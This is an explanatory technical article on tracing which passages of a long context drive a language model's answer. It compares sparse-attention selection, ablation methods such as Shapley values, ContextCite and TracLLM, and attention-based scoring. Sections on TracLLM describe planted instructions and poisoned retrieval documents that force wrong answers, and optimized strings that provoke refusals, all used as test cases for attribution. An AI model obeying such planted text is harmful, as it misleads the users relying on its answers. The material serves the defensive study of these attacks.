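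The smaller modified model, with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged 57.1% on five mathematics benchmarks. A version without the second, linear branch averaged 36.7%, and a version without the selected tokens averaged 42.9%. A log of the 256 selected tokens would therefore describe only part of what the model uses. DeepSeek-V4 poses a similar problem. A passage that its indexer never picks can still affect the answer, because the 128:1 layers read every complete compressed entry.

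### What indexers pick

Whether a passage appears in the selection record is only weak evidence of whether it drove the answer. Irrelevant passages can appear because an indexer selects a fixed number of positions for every token, even when only one sentence matters.

Zan and colleagues published a detailed example from a retrieval test. The prompt contains 78 lines, each pairing one random identifier with another, and ends with a question that only one line answers. In layer 26, the question's tokens selected on average 58% of the tokens in the correct line, compared with 22% across all lines. These figures exclude the window of recent tokens, which the layer always reads. Within the correct line, the indexer favoured the identifier from the question, its value and the "is:" between them.

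The indexer evidently found the right line, but that line would have been hard to identify from the list of selected tokens alone. The prompt has about 6,000 tokens, and the layer reads 2,048 of them, always including the first 16 and the latest 1,024. The indexer selects the other 1,008 from roughly 5,000 tokens, so even a random choice would take about 20% of every line. About 65 lines lie outside the recent window. If they are equally long, only about 4% of the tokens selected from them came from the correct line. The indexer also picked heavily from the task description at the start of the prompt.

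In the lawyer's file, 1,008 places would be less than 1% of the text, so a passage would be less likely to be selected by chance. But the example comes from one short prompt and one layer, so it cannot show how often an indexer finds the right passage in a long document.

The same case study compared the indexer's selections with dense attention in four layers. On average, only 56% to 66% of the selected tokens were among the 2,048 that dense attention weighted most, but the selection held 95% to 98% of the dense attention weight. The indexer had found the few tokens with large weights and filled many of the remaining places with tokens that had almost none. If the termination letter appears in a list of 2,048 selected tokens, the list alone does not show whether its tokens had large weights or almost none.

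Position also strongly affects what gets selected. Lai and colleagues plotted which blocks several attention groups selected in MiniMax's model. All of the groups mostly selected nearby blocks and the first block of the text, plus a few distant blocks that differed from group to group. In early experiments, the researchers forced the model to read the first block and a local window. They later forced it to read only the block containing the current token, and the indexer still learned to select the first block and nearby blocks.

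The first tokens attract attention whatever they contain. The attention weights in each head must add up to one, so when little of the text is useful to a head, the weight often goes to the first tokens, which researchers call attention sinks. If the unrelated invoice were the first document in the lawyer's file, parts of it would show up in most selections.

Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they plotted the 256 selected tokens for two mathematics problems. Most were recent, and others were punctuation marks and tokens at the start. When a model reasons at length, the recent tokens are its own earlier words, so much of the record for a long answer may refer to the answer itself and not to the documents.

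An auditor can partly correct for these habits by asking an unrelated question about the same file and comparing the two records. If the indexer picks the invoice as often for a question about delivery addresses as for the question about when the contract ends, the auditor learns nothing specific about the end date from that selection. If it picks the letter far more often for the contract question, the letter is at least a good candidate for further tests.

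The distant picks affect output quality. Lai and colleagues trained a comparison model that had no indexer and read the same total number of tokens, always taken from the first block and the most recent text. It was worse at predicting text from agent tasks throughout training. A few tokens can also matter more than their number suggests, as Bai and colleagues found when they looked for layers that could reuse another layer's selection. They first removed half of the indexers, choosing the layers whose attention output changed least with a borrowed selection, and the average score on three long-context benchmarks fell from 54.0 to 49.8. Removing every second indexer without any measurement gave a higher score, 50.7.

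Their explanation is that a borrowed selection can miss a few critical tokens whose importance becomes apparent only in later layers, where the errors add up. This also limits what an auditor can conclude from a replay whose selections match the original almost perfectly, because the missing token might be the month in the letter's date.

### Whether sparse attention makes models easier to explain

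Long before large models used sparse attention to save computation, researchers hoped it could help explain a model's output. If most attention weights are exactly zero, the rest should point to a short list of influential words. Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* on two sentiment classification tasks and one topic classification task. They used small transformers and BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word in both directions. They replaced softmax with functions that can set weights to exactly zero, one of which had adjustable sparsity. They estimated each input word's influence by computing gradients and by removing words one at a time.

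They measured how evenly the influence on each internal state was spread across words, on a scale from 0, where a single word determines the state, to 1, where all words affect it equally. The averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.93 with softmax attention and from 0.46 to 0.91 with sparse attention, so even a short list of states could depend on many words. They then compared the attention weights with the estimated influence of each word. On film reviews, the correlation fell as attention became sparser, which made the weights a worse guide to the influential words.

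The paper's claim that sparser attention spreads influence over more input words is less secure, because the printed correlations have the opposite sign. Meister and colleagues also mention a 2020 study in which sparsity did make attention more useful as an explanation, and they acknowledge that their estimates of influence are not a ground truth. Results from their small classifiers can't provide error rates for a modern indexer, but they show that sparse attention weights in trained models can fall on states that mix information from many words.

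Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, got a more encouraging result by training models to have few connections. They added a gate to each connection between two tokens in each attention head. Then they continued training two existing models with a penalty on the expected number of open gates, while requiring the models to predict text almost as well as before. Only 0.22% of the connections stayed open in GPT-2, a small model, and 0.44% in OLMo-7B, which has seven billion parameters.

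The researchers then looked for the circuit behind each of several simple tasks, a small set of components that accounts for at least 90% of the model's preference for the right answer over a wrong one. They ranked the components by replacing each one's activity with its activity on an altered prompt and measuring how much the preference changed. For copying a sequence of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads and the original needed 61. Across the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

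This study may have found a benefit where the earlier one didn't because their methods differed. In a BiLSTM, information passes from word to word without attention, so sparse attention cannot stop it from mixing. Draye and colleagues applied their penalty to every attention layer of a transformer, where information moves between tokens only through attention. The penalty therefore blocked most of the indirect routes as well as the direct ones.

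The selectors in DeepSeek's and MiniMax's models are instead meant to reduce the computation that long texts require, and their training does not reward simple routes from a passage to the answer. Draye and colleagues point out that top-k selection also gives every token the same number of connections, whereas in their GPT-2 a token has far fewer than one open connection per head on average. They trained on sequences of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo, so a layer that selects 2,048 tokens would have selected every token in them. It is not known whether their method would produce simple circuits for a case file of 131,072 tokens. An auditor who applied it to the lawyer's model would also be studying an altered copy, which might not use the letter in the same way as the original.

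In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations. They add that components outside a circuit may still play important roles, such as handling unusual cases.

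## Removing passages and measuring the change

The most direct way to test whether the termination letter mattered is to remove it and see what happens to the answer. Researchers call this an ablation. The auditor removes or masks some passages and, as in a replay, has the model compute the probability of the recorded response. Each measurement takes one forward pass, or one run of the model over an input.

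Ablation methods differ in which passages they remove together and in how they turn the measurements into scores. Both choices matter in the lawyer's file, where two passages give the same date.

### Leave-one-out

The simplest method removes one passage at a time and calculates its necessity score:

score of passage i = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without i, Q)

Liu and colleagues count n + 1 forward passes when the method is applied to n passages, one with the full context and one with each passage removed. If an auditor divides the lawyer's 131,072-token file into 1,024 passages of 128 tokens, auditing one answer takes 1,025 forward passes, each over all or almost all of the file.

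Suppose the model states the end date in a full sentence. That sentence is less probable than the date alone, so the invented figures below are lower than the earlier ones. The email with the wrong date (C) and the invoice (D) stay in the file throughout.

| Present besides C and D | Log-probability of the answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither A nor B | −4.0 | 2% |
| Letter (A) only | −0.5 | 61% |
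| Memo (B) only | −0.5 | 61% |
| A and B | −0.4 | 67% |

Leave-one-out gives the letter a score of −0.4 − (−0.5) = 0.1. The memo also gets 0.1. Removing both lowers the log-probability by 3.6, but leave-one-out doesn't measure this drop because it removes only one passage at a time.

The score of 0.1 correctly measures the effect of removing this one document from an otherwise complete file. A lawyer who worries that the answer depends on a single document needs that number. But it is misleading for someone who wants to know where the date came from, because the letter's score is close to that of the irrelevant invoice.

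### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain among players. Here the passages are the players. Starting without them, the auditor adds them to the input one at a time and notes how much each one raises the log-probability when it arrives. A passage's Shapley value is its average contribution over every possible order:

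φ(i) = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the log-probability of the response when the context contains only the passages in S, and |S| is the number of passages in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the passages in which exactly those in S come before i.

With C and D fixed, the contract case has two players and two orders:

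- If the letter comes first, it raises the log-probability from −4.0 to −0.5, a contribution of 3.5.
- If the memo comes first, the letter raises it from −0.5 to −0.4, a contribution of 0.1.

The average is (3.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 1.8, and by the same calculation the memo also gets 1.8.

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) describes this as the only rule that satisfies four standard axioms. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the total gain, as they do here (1.8 + 1.8 = 3.6). Symmetry requires equal scores for documents that contribute equally in every combination, as the letter and memo do. The third axiom requires a score of zero for a document that never adds anything. Additivity requires that if a game's gains are the sums of the gains in other games, its scores are the sums of the scores in those games.

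The 1.8 is the letter's share of the credit for the whole gain. It doesn't predict the result of any single removal, since taking out the letter causes a drop of 0.1 if the memo is there and 3.5 if it isn't. The share also depends on how many documents in the file contain the same fact. If ten documents gave the date and any one of them were enough, each would get about a tenth of the credit, even though the letter's text would be the same.

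*Fair Document Valuation* treats a negative value as a sign that the search should not have retrieved the document. That makes sense for the paper's subject, a system that pays publishers for useful material, but not for a lawyer who needs to know about the email with the wrong date.

Computing exact Shapley values for n passages takes 2ⁿ passes, one for every subset. That is 64 passes for the six retrieved documents in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026), but more than a billion for 30 passages. Auditors therefore usually draw random orders of the passages and average each passage's effect over them, which takes about n passes per order. Twenty orders of the lawyer's 1,024 passages would take about 20,000 passes.

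### Fitting a simple model to random removals

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, removes many passages at once and works out their separate effects by regression. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random subset of the passages, keeping each one with probability 1/2.
2. Compute the probability p of the original response with only that subset in the context, and convert it to log(p / (1 − p)). This scale has no upper or lower limit, which suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1.
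3. Repeat this for, say, 32 subsets.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the converted probability from the list of passages present, and use its weights as the scores.

The fit minimizes

Σ over subsets of (measured value − b − Σⱼ wⱼ xⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

where xⱼ is 1 if passage j was present and 0 if not, wⱼ is its weight and b is a constant. The second sum is the Lasso penalty, which pushes most weights to exactly zero.

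The penalty makes 32 measurements enough for an example with 98 sentences. Without it, a regression would need at least as many measurements as unknown weights. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a typical statement depends on only a few sentences, counting a sentence as relevant if removing it at least halves or doubles the statement's probability. If k of d passages matter, the number of measurements needed in theory is proportional to k log d. By that formula, the lawyer's 1,024 passages would need only about half again as many measurements as 98 passages, if the number of relevant passages stays the same and their effects are additive.

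In the contract case, the effects of A and B are not additive. If the auditor measured the four combinations of A and B equally often and fitted the linear model without a penalty, each passage would get a weight of 2.3. This improves on leave-one-out because both passages would stand out clearly. But the fitted model would predict a probability of 35% with one passage present, when the true figure is 61%, and 85% with both, when the true figure is 67%. A linear model can't represent a case where either passage alone is enough. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this kind of problem when many passages repeat the same information, and suggest leaving a few random removals out of the fit to check the predictions.

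The same passes can be used to score every sentence of a long response, because each pass gives the probabilities of all the response's tokens. However, the method scores each sentence with the earlier part of the response in place. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," the method may find no source for the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first.

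ContextCite draws its subsets without looking at the results so far. Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, choose each subset in the light of the earlier ones. A multi-armed bandit is a gambler's problem: which slot machine to play next, given the winnings so far. Their reward for a subset S of passages is the average log-probability per token,

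V(S) = (1/T) Σₜ log p(rₜ | Q, S, r₁ … rₜ₋₁)

where T is the number of tokens in the response. They also assume that V(S) is roughly a constant plus the sum of the weights of the passages in S. The method starts with a broad bell-shaped distribution over the possible weights. In each round it draws one set of weights at random from the current distribution, keeps the passages whose drawn weight is positive, measures V for that subset, and updates the distribution. Passages that seem useful therefore stay in most subsets, while uncertain ones go in and out. The final scores are the mean weights, and each round costs one pass.

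Pan and colleagues argue that the method also captures interactions between passages, and show an example with 11 passages in which the estimated weights of related passages are correlated. This evidence is weak because the matrix behind these correlations is updated only with the list of passages included in each round. The measured rewards affect the matrix only by influencing which subsets are tried later, so the correlations mainly reflect which passages the method tried together. An auditor would learn more about the letter and the memo by removing both.

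### Searching by groups

TracLLM, by Wang and colleagues, is designed to find the K most influential passages in a long context without scoring each passage individually. It divides the text into halves, quarters and so on until there are more than K groups. Then it scores each group, keeps the K highest-scoring ones, splits those in half and repeats until every remaining group is a single passage.

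For the lawyer's 1,024 passages and K = 5, the search would start with eight groups of 128 passages. It would keep five, split them into ten groups of 64, and reach single passages in the eighth round. With 20 random orders per round, the Shapley calculation would take about 1,560 passes, compared with roughly 20,000 if it treated every passage separately. The passes also get shorter, because the model reads only the groups still in the search. If the search drops a group that contains an important passage, it cannot recover that passage later.

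Wang and colleagues also changed the scoring so that TracLLM averages only the largest 20% of a passage's contributions across the random orders, instead of all of them. In the contract case, the letter and the memo would almost certainly each score 3.5, the contribution each makes when the other is absent. This makes passages with duplicates easier to find, but the two scores would add up to 7.0, nearly twice the total gain, so they are useful for ranking passages but no longer divide the credit between them. TracLLM then takes the highest of this score and two others, one from leave-one-out and one from a test that gives the model each group alone.

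The paper includes a proof that the search with exact Shapley values finds all the responsible passages when the model gives the answer only if all of them are present, and also when any one of them is enough. In both cases, K must be at least the number of responsible passages. The proof doesn't cover mixtures of the two, such as an answer that needs one passage together with either of two others. It also doesn't cover the errors from sampling only some orders.

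### Making leave-one-out cheaper

AttriBoT, by Liu and colleagues, keeps the leave-one-out score and combines several ways to compute it faster:

- **Caching.** The software reuses the stored keys and values of all the text before the missing passage. This saves about half the computation in theory, and gave a speedup of 1.6 in practice.
- **Groups first.** The method removes whole paragraphs, keeps only those with the highest scores, and then tests the sentences inside them.
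- **A smaller model.** A cheap model from the same family computes the scores for the large model's response.
- **Pruning.** The small model shortens the list of candidates, and the large model scores only those.

Suppose the auditor divides the lawyer's 1,024 passages into 32 groups and keeps the best six. Testing the groups takes 33 passes and testing the 192 passages inside those six takes another 193, for a total of 226 instead of 1,025. In most of those passes, the model reads less than a fifth of the file.

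To check the shortcuts, Liu and colleagues compared them with exact leave-one-out scores from Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The correlation between a paragraph's score and the sum of its sentences' scores was 0.97. Scores from an 8-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70B model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.88. Together, the shortcuts made the calculation more than 300 times faster.

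These figures measure how closely AttriBoT matches leave-one-out, so it also reproduces the letter's score of 0.1. Grouping helps only if the duplicates are in the same group. If the memo follows the letter in the file, removing their group reveals the loss of 3.6, but the next step again gives each 0.1. A small model is also a risky substitute when the large one has a selector, since the small one might read passages that the large one never received.

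### Comparing whole distributions

All the methods so far track the probability of the response that the model gave. ARC-JSD, which Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, propose, compares the probabilities of every token in the vocabulary with and without a sentence. For each position j in the response, let Pⱼ be the model's distribution over the next token with the full context, and Pⱼ′ the distribution without sentence i. The score is

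JSD(i) = Σⱼ [ ½ KL(Pⱼ ‖ Mⱼ) + ½ KL(Pⱼ′ ‖ Mⱼ) ], where Mⱼ = ½ (Pⱼ + Pⱼ′)

The expression in brackets is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It ranges from zero for identical distributions to one bit for completely different ones. The method needs n + 1 passes, the same as leave-one-out.

ARC-JSD compares the probabilities of all tokens, so it can detect a passage that changes the probabilities of the alternatives even when the chosen word stays equally probable. But a divergence has no sign, so it can't distinguish a passage that supported the answer from one that worked against it. In the earlier table for the contract case, removing the letter lowered the probability of the right date from 0.90 to 0.88, and removing the email raised it to 0.96. If we treat the date as a single token and everything else as one alternative, the letter's divergence is 0.0007 bits and the email's is 0.010. ARC-JSD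 would therefore rank the email with the wrong date well above the letter that gave the right one.

Li and colleagues suggest marking an answer as "low-evidence" if every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, because the model then either answered from memory or received irrelevant passages. The lawyer's answer would also get this label, but its scores are low because the letter and the memo can replace each other. An auditor should therefore search for duplicates before concluding that the context didn't matter.

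Li and colleagues tested ARC-JSD on four Qwen2 and Gemma2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They checked whether the top-scoring sentence was one that the dataset lists as evidence, and reported an average accuracy gain of about 10.7% over earlier methods. The dataset labels mark sentences that support the answer, so this test can't establish which sentences influenced the model. The longest contexts, in MuSiQue, averaged 94 sentences. At that length, ARC-JSD needs about 95 passes, compared with 32 or 256 for ContextCite, depending on its settings.

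The following table compares the costs for the lawyer's file.

| Method | Forward passes for n passages | For n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 1,025 |
| ARC-JSD | n + 1 | 1,025 |
| AttriBoT, groups first | groups + passages in the groups kept + 2 | 226 with 32 groups, keeping 6 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ | about 10³⁰⁸ |
| Sampled Shapley values | about n per random order | about 20,000 with 20 orders |
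| TracLLM, Shapley part | at most 2K per order and round | about 1,560 with K = 5 and 20 orders |
| ContextCite | chosen by the auditor | 32 to 256 in the original tests |
| Bandit method | chosen by the auditor | 20 to 100 in the original tests |

The low numbers in the last two rows come from much shorter texts. The bandit method has no Lasso penalty, so 100 measurements could hardly separate the effects of 1,024 passages.

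### Testing the methods by further removal

Researchers need some way to tell which method gives better scores, and most of them use one of two tests that Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe. The top-k log-probability drop removes the k passages with the highest scores all at once:

drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k, Q)

A larger drop means the method found more important passages. The linear datamodeling score uses random removals instead. For each random subset, the tester adds up the scores of the passages still present and treats the sum as a prediction. The linear datamodeling score is the Spearman rank correlation between these predictions and the measured probabilities, so it equals 1 when both rank the subsets in the same order.

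Both tests can miss the problem in the contract case. Suppose removing the file's cover page happens to lower the log-probability by 0.15. Leave-one-out would rank the cover page first, ahead of the letter with 0.1. With k = 1, it would also score higher on the test than a method that ranks the letter and memo highest, 0.15 to 0.1. No method can score higher than leave-one-out with k = 1, because the test measures the same thing leave-one-out does. The other method scores higher only with k = 2, when removing both the letter and the memo lowers the log-probability by 3.6.

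The linear datamodeling score can't distinguish the two methods either if the random removals involve only the letter and memo. One method scores each document 0.1 and the other scores each 1.8, but both correctly rank two documents above one and one above none, so both get a perfect 1. The score can distinguish them only if the removals include other passages with effects of their own.

A more general weakness is that the tests use removal, as the methods do. If deleting a sentence disturbs the model for a reason unrelated to the sentence's content, the method gives it a high score and the test confirms that score.

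With that reservation, the results favour methods that remove passages in combination. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and several cheaper methods, including one that compares the meaning of each sentence with the response. All the texts fitted into a context of 8,192 tokens, a sixteenth the length of the lawyer's file.

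Pan and colleagues compared their bandit method with Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random subsets using a weighted regression. The table gives the average drop per token after removing the top three sentences, for Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 HotpotQA questions.

| Forward passes | Bandit method | Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.617 | 0.362 |
| 40 | 0.676 | 0.614 |
| 60 | 0.691 | 0.666 |
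| 100 | 0.693 | 0.704 |

The bandit method is much better with few passes, but it hardly improves after 60, and Kernel SHAP overtakes it at 100. In the version published in July 2026, Pan and colleagues report that it saves up to 30% of the passes. The inputs averaged only about 2,100 tokens, and 100 passes took 34 seconds per question. With 40 passes, ContextCite reached a drop of 0.591, smaller than either of the other methods. That conflicts with a comparison by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, in which ContextCite found more influential sentences than Kernel SHAP, especially with few removals. The number of passes explains part of the disagreement. In another of Pan and colleagues' measures on HotpotQA, which compares the model's new response with the original, ContextCite was ahead of Kernel SHAP at 20 passes and behind it at 40.

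### Planted text as a known cause

A researcher can also test a method by inserting text that makes the model give a particular wrong answer, confirming that it does, and checking whether the method finds the inserted text. Precision is the share of reported passages that contain inserted text, and recall is the share of passages with inserted text that the method reports.

Wang and colleagues used this approach for their main experiments with TracLLM. In one, they took 100 long documents from each of three datasets and inserted the same instruction at five random places in each document. The instruction was to output a specific wrong answer when given the question. They divided the documents into 100-word passages and had each method report five passages. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a server with four A100 GPUs. The documents averaged about 11,200 words in MuSiQue and 18,400 in NarrativeQA.

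| Method | MuSiQue: precision / recall | Seconds | NarrativeQA: precision / recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192 | 0.21 / 0.18 | 464 |
| Shapley, 5 orders | 0.68 / 0.55 | 456 | 0.71 / 0.63 | 1,043 |
| Shapley, 20 orders | 0.95 / 0.78 | 1,876 | 0.93 / 0.82 | 4,280 |
| ContextCite, 500 removals | 0.72 / 0.60 | 411 | 0.78 / 0.69 | 648 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 404 | 0.96 / 0.84 | 645 |
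| Each passage alone | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4 | 0.95 / 0.83 | 5 |

Leave-one-out failed because the text contained five copies of the instruction, so removing one still left four, the same problem that the contract case illustrates. Shapley values found the copies, but only with enough random orders, and TracLLM was about as accurate in a fifth to a seventh of the time. TracLLM's speed advantage grows with the length of the text. For an artificial text of 40,000 words, Wang and colleagues estimated from a single example that Shapley values would take 18 times as long.

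A recall of 0.77 is better than it looks. The planted instructions often ran across the boundary between two passages, and the MuSiQue figures imply that about six passages per document contained some of the planted text, so a method that reports only five can't find them all.

In the last row of the table, giving the model one passage at a time, with no other context, was about as accurate as TracLLM and roughly a hundred times faster. This worked because each copy of the instruction was enough on its own to produce the wrong answer. When the text contained only one copy, TracLLM had a higher average recall, 0.93 compared with 0.84. Wang and colleagues then planted two texts that worked only together. One gave the favourite phrase of a person named Bob, and the other was an instruction to output Bob's favourite phrase. TracLLM's recall was 0.95, compared with 0.14 for testing passages one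 at a time. This experiment used GPT-4o-mini. The researchers couldn't obtain the probability of a fixed response from it, so they measured how much the wording of its new outputs overlapped with the original one.

This suggests that an auditor try each passage alone first, because it takes seconds, and run a slower search if no single passage reproduces the answer. A passage that does is still only a candidate, since it may have had little effect in the full context.

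Wang and colleagues also planted false documents in a search collection. The system retrieved 50 texts for each question, up to five of them planted. On questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of Google searches, TracLLM had a precision of 0.89 and took 144 seconds. Shapley values with 20 orders had the same precision but took 304 seconds, and leave-one-out had a precision of 0.24. In a separate run with three planted documents per question, removing the five texts TracLLM reported cut the attack's success rate from 50% to 7%. Without any attack, the model gave the same wrong answers to 5% of the questions.

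Planted text is useful because researchers know what they put in, but it is usually easier to find than an ordinary source. The planted instructions contained the wrong answer word for word. Searching for the passages closest in meaning to the output gave a precision of 0.72 on MuSiQue, the same as ContextCite. In the lawyer's file, an ordinary search for "31 March 2025" would find the letter and the memo just as easily. It is harder to find the sources of answers that the model paraphrased, calculated or pieced together from several documents.

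The planted text may also not be the cause. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted optimized strings of characters into Wikipedia articles to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarize them. For an article about Tupper Lake in New York, ContextCite attributed the refusal to an ordinary sentence about a protester who set himself on fire. This was counted as an error, but the model refused to summarize the article even without the planted string. A sound test therefore also includes a run on the clean text, to confirm that the model behaves differently without the planted text.

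Ordinary answers have no comparable ground truth. Wang and colleagues used TracLLM to find the most influential text for each answer on the Natural Questions dataset, and GPT-4o-mini judged that 77% of these texts supported the answer. The other 23% may be errors by TracLLM, or the answering model may have relied on texts that didn't support its answers.

### Choosing the size of a passage

An auditor has to divide the text before running any of these methods, and how they divide it affects the scores. Wang and colleagues repeated their planted-instruction test on MuSiQue with three ways of dividing the documents, again reporting five passages each time.

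| Unit | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| 100 words | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| Paragraph | 0.57 | 0.99 |

Much of the difference comes from how many units contain planted text. Judging from the figures, each document had planted text in about three paragraphs but nearly seven sentences. Five paragraphs were therefore enough to include all the planted text, along with two paragraphs that had none. Removing the reported units stopped almost all the attacks under all three ways of dividing the text, but the divisions differ in how much a person then has to read.

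When Cohen-Wang and colleagues used single words as units, ContextCite's scores predicted the effects of random removals less well. They suggest that a statement can depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do. In the contract case, "31", "March" and "2025" might each get a high score, because removing any one of them leaves the date incomplete. With large units, opposite effects can partly cancel out. If the letter and the email with the wrong date were in one block, for example, that block could get a score near zero.

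It makes sense to divide the document along its own structure, with one letter, clause or email per unit, and to split only the units that matter into sentences. Copies should go into one unit even if they are far apart in the file. An auditor who treats the letter and the memo as a single passage gets a leave-one-out score of 3.6 from two forward passes.

### Deletion can change the text that remains

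Removing a sentence can change the meaning of its neighbours. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give this example: "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John. The termination letter could easily have the same problem if one sentence names the supply contract and the next reads "It ends on 31 March 2025". If the auditor deletes the first sentence, the date may seem to belong to a different contract, and the first sentence then gets a high score although it contains no date. That sentence did matter for the answer, but its score combines the loss of its own information with the damage to the next sentence.

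Headings raise the same issue. In the HotpotQA tests, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept a document's title if any of the document's sentences remained. Otherwise the model would have received sentences without the title that identified their subject.

The damage is greatest in methods that remove a lot at once. ContextCite keeps each sentence with probability 1/2, so for a text of 98 sentences, nearly all its subsets contain between 34 and 64 of them. It then uses the model's behaviour on these unnatural, gap-filled texts to explain an answer based on all 98 sentences. Shapley values average over subsets of every size, from a single passage to the whole text. Leave-one-out stays closest to the original text, which is its main advantage over the other methods, but it misses passages that have duplicates.

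Deletion can also make a selector pick other text, as in the earlier example with the search step. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mention placeholders as an alternative, but a placeholder also changes the input, and a model may react to a conspicuous "[removed]" in the middle of a contract file. An auditor can avoid leaving gaps by keeping the letter and the memo in place and changing only the date in both. If the answer changes to the new date, that is evidence that they influenced it.

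## Reading influence from attention and other internal signals

Measuring influence by removing passages takes at least a few dozen forward passes per answer, and often thousands. But a single pass produces numbers that look like influence scores, because each attention head assigns a weight to every token it reads. With an open-weights model, an auditor can feed in the lawyer's file and the recorded answer, then add up the attention from the answer's tokens to the termination letter.

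Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, so a 20-token answer about a 131,072-token file involves some 2.7 billion attention weights. Fast attention software doesn't store them, but an auditor can recompute the ones that matter from the model's internal states. It is harder to turn them into scores that match the effect of removing a passage.

### Why attention weight is not effect

Suppose a token has weight a and value v in a head whose output, the weighted sum of the values, is o. Deleting the token takes a·v out of the sum. The remaining weights add up to 1 − a, so the softmax scales them up by 1/(1 − a), and the new output is (o − a·v)/(1 − a). The change is therefore

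new output − o = a/(1 − a) · (o − v)

*Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to choose which cache entries to delete. The effect of deleting a token depends on both its weight and how far its value lies from the head's output. If a heavily weighted token's value matches the output, deleting it leaves the output unchanged, because the other tokens already produce the same result.

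In the invented example below, each value is a single number, although real values are long lists of numbers. The head's output is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.05 × (−4) + 0.15 × 0 = 0.6.

| Text | Weight | Value | Change in output if deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the letter | 0.40 | 1 | −0.27 |
| Date in the memo | 0.40 | 1 | −0.27 |
| Wrong date in the email | 0.05 | −4 | +0.24 |
| Everything else | 0.15 | 0 | +0.11 |

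The email has an eighth of the letter's weight, but deleting it changes the output almost as much. Duplicates cause the same problem as in leave-one-out. Deleting the letter and the memo together moves the output from 0.6 to −1.0, far more than you would expect from deleting each one separately.

The formula describes one head at one step, with everything else held fixed. In the whole model, removing the letter also changes the states of later tokens that attend to it. Bilal and colleagues also multiply the change by the head's output matrix, which shows how much of it enters the model's running state, but in their tests this improved the choice of cache entries only slightly. The source of the queries mattered more. With a small cache on Mistral-7B, replacing queries from the end of the prompt with queries from a short trial answer raised the average score on a set of long-text tasks from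 35.9 to 39.8. Attention from the question is therefore a poor substitute for attention from the answer, and an auditor can use the tokens of the recorded answer directly.

Researchers have argued about whether attention explains a model's output since 2019, when Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) summarize its two main findings: attention weights correlated poorly with other measures of importance, such as gradients, and changing the weights often had little effect on the output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied, also in 2019, with *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights separately for each input while keeping the rest of the model fixed, which doesn't show that a model trained as a whole would use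 such weights. They also argued that finding a second possible explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on what one expects of an explanation. The four later worked together on the design described earlier, in which a classifier reads only an extracted snippet.

For an auditor, the useful question is narrower: whether some combination of attention weights predicts what removing a passage would do.

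### AT2: learning which heads to trust

AT2, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, gives each head its own coefficient. Their example is a question about field goals in a report of an American football game. While Phi-3.5-mini writes its answer, one head in layer 19 attends to the three distances that the answer mentions, and heads in two other layers attend to unrelated parts of the report. A plain average over all heads mixes the useful signal with the rest. AT2 instead computes

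score of a passage = Σ over heads h of θₕ · (attention from the answer to the passage in head h)

where the attention is summed over the passage's tokens and averaged over the answer's tokens. The coefficient θₕ states how far to rely on head h.

To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples and measured the probability of each answer under 32 random removals of passages, much as ContextCite does. They converted these probabilities to the unbounded scale that ContextCite uses, then fitted the coefficients so that the summed scores of the remaining passages correlated with the converted values as closely as possible. Llama-3.1-8B needs 1,024 coefficients, which an auditor can reuse for later answers from that model.

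Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. Scoring a new answer takes less than half the time of one forward pass, even if the software has to recompute the attention weights. Compared with a method that needs 32 passes for each answer, AT2 saves computation after scoring about 2,000 answers on texts of similar length.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on 400 examples from each dataset, using the top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score. AT2 performed about as well as ContextCite's regression with many removals, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general instruction dataset worked about as well as those learned from the task itself. They also used AT2's scores to cut HotpotQA contexts down to the most important passages, and the models' answers improved.

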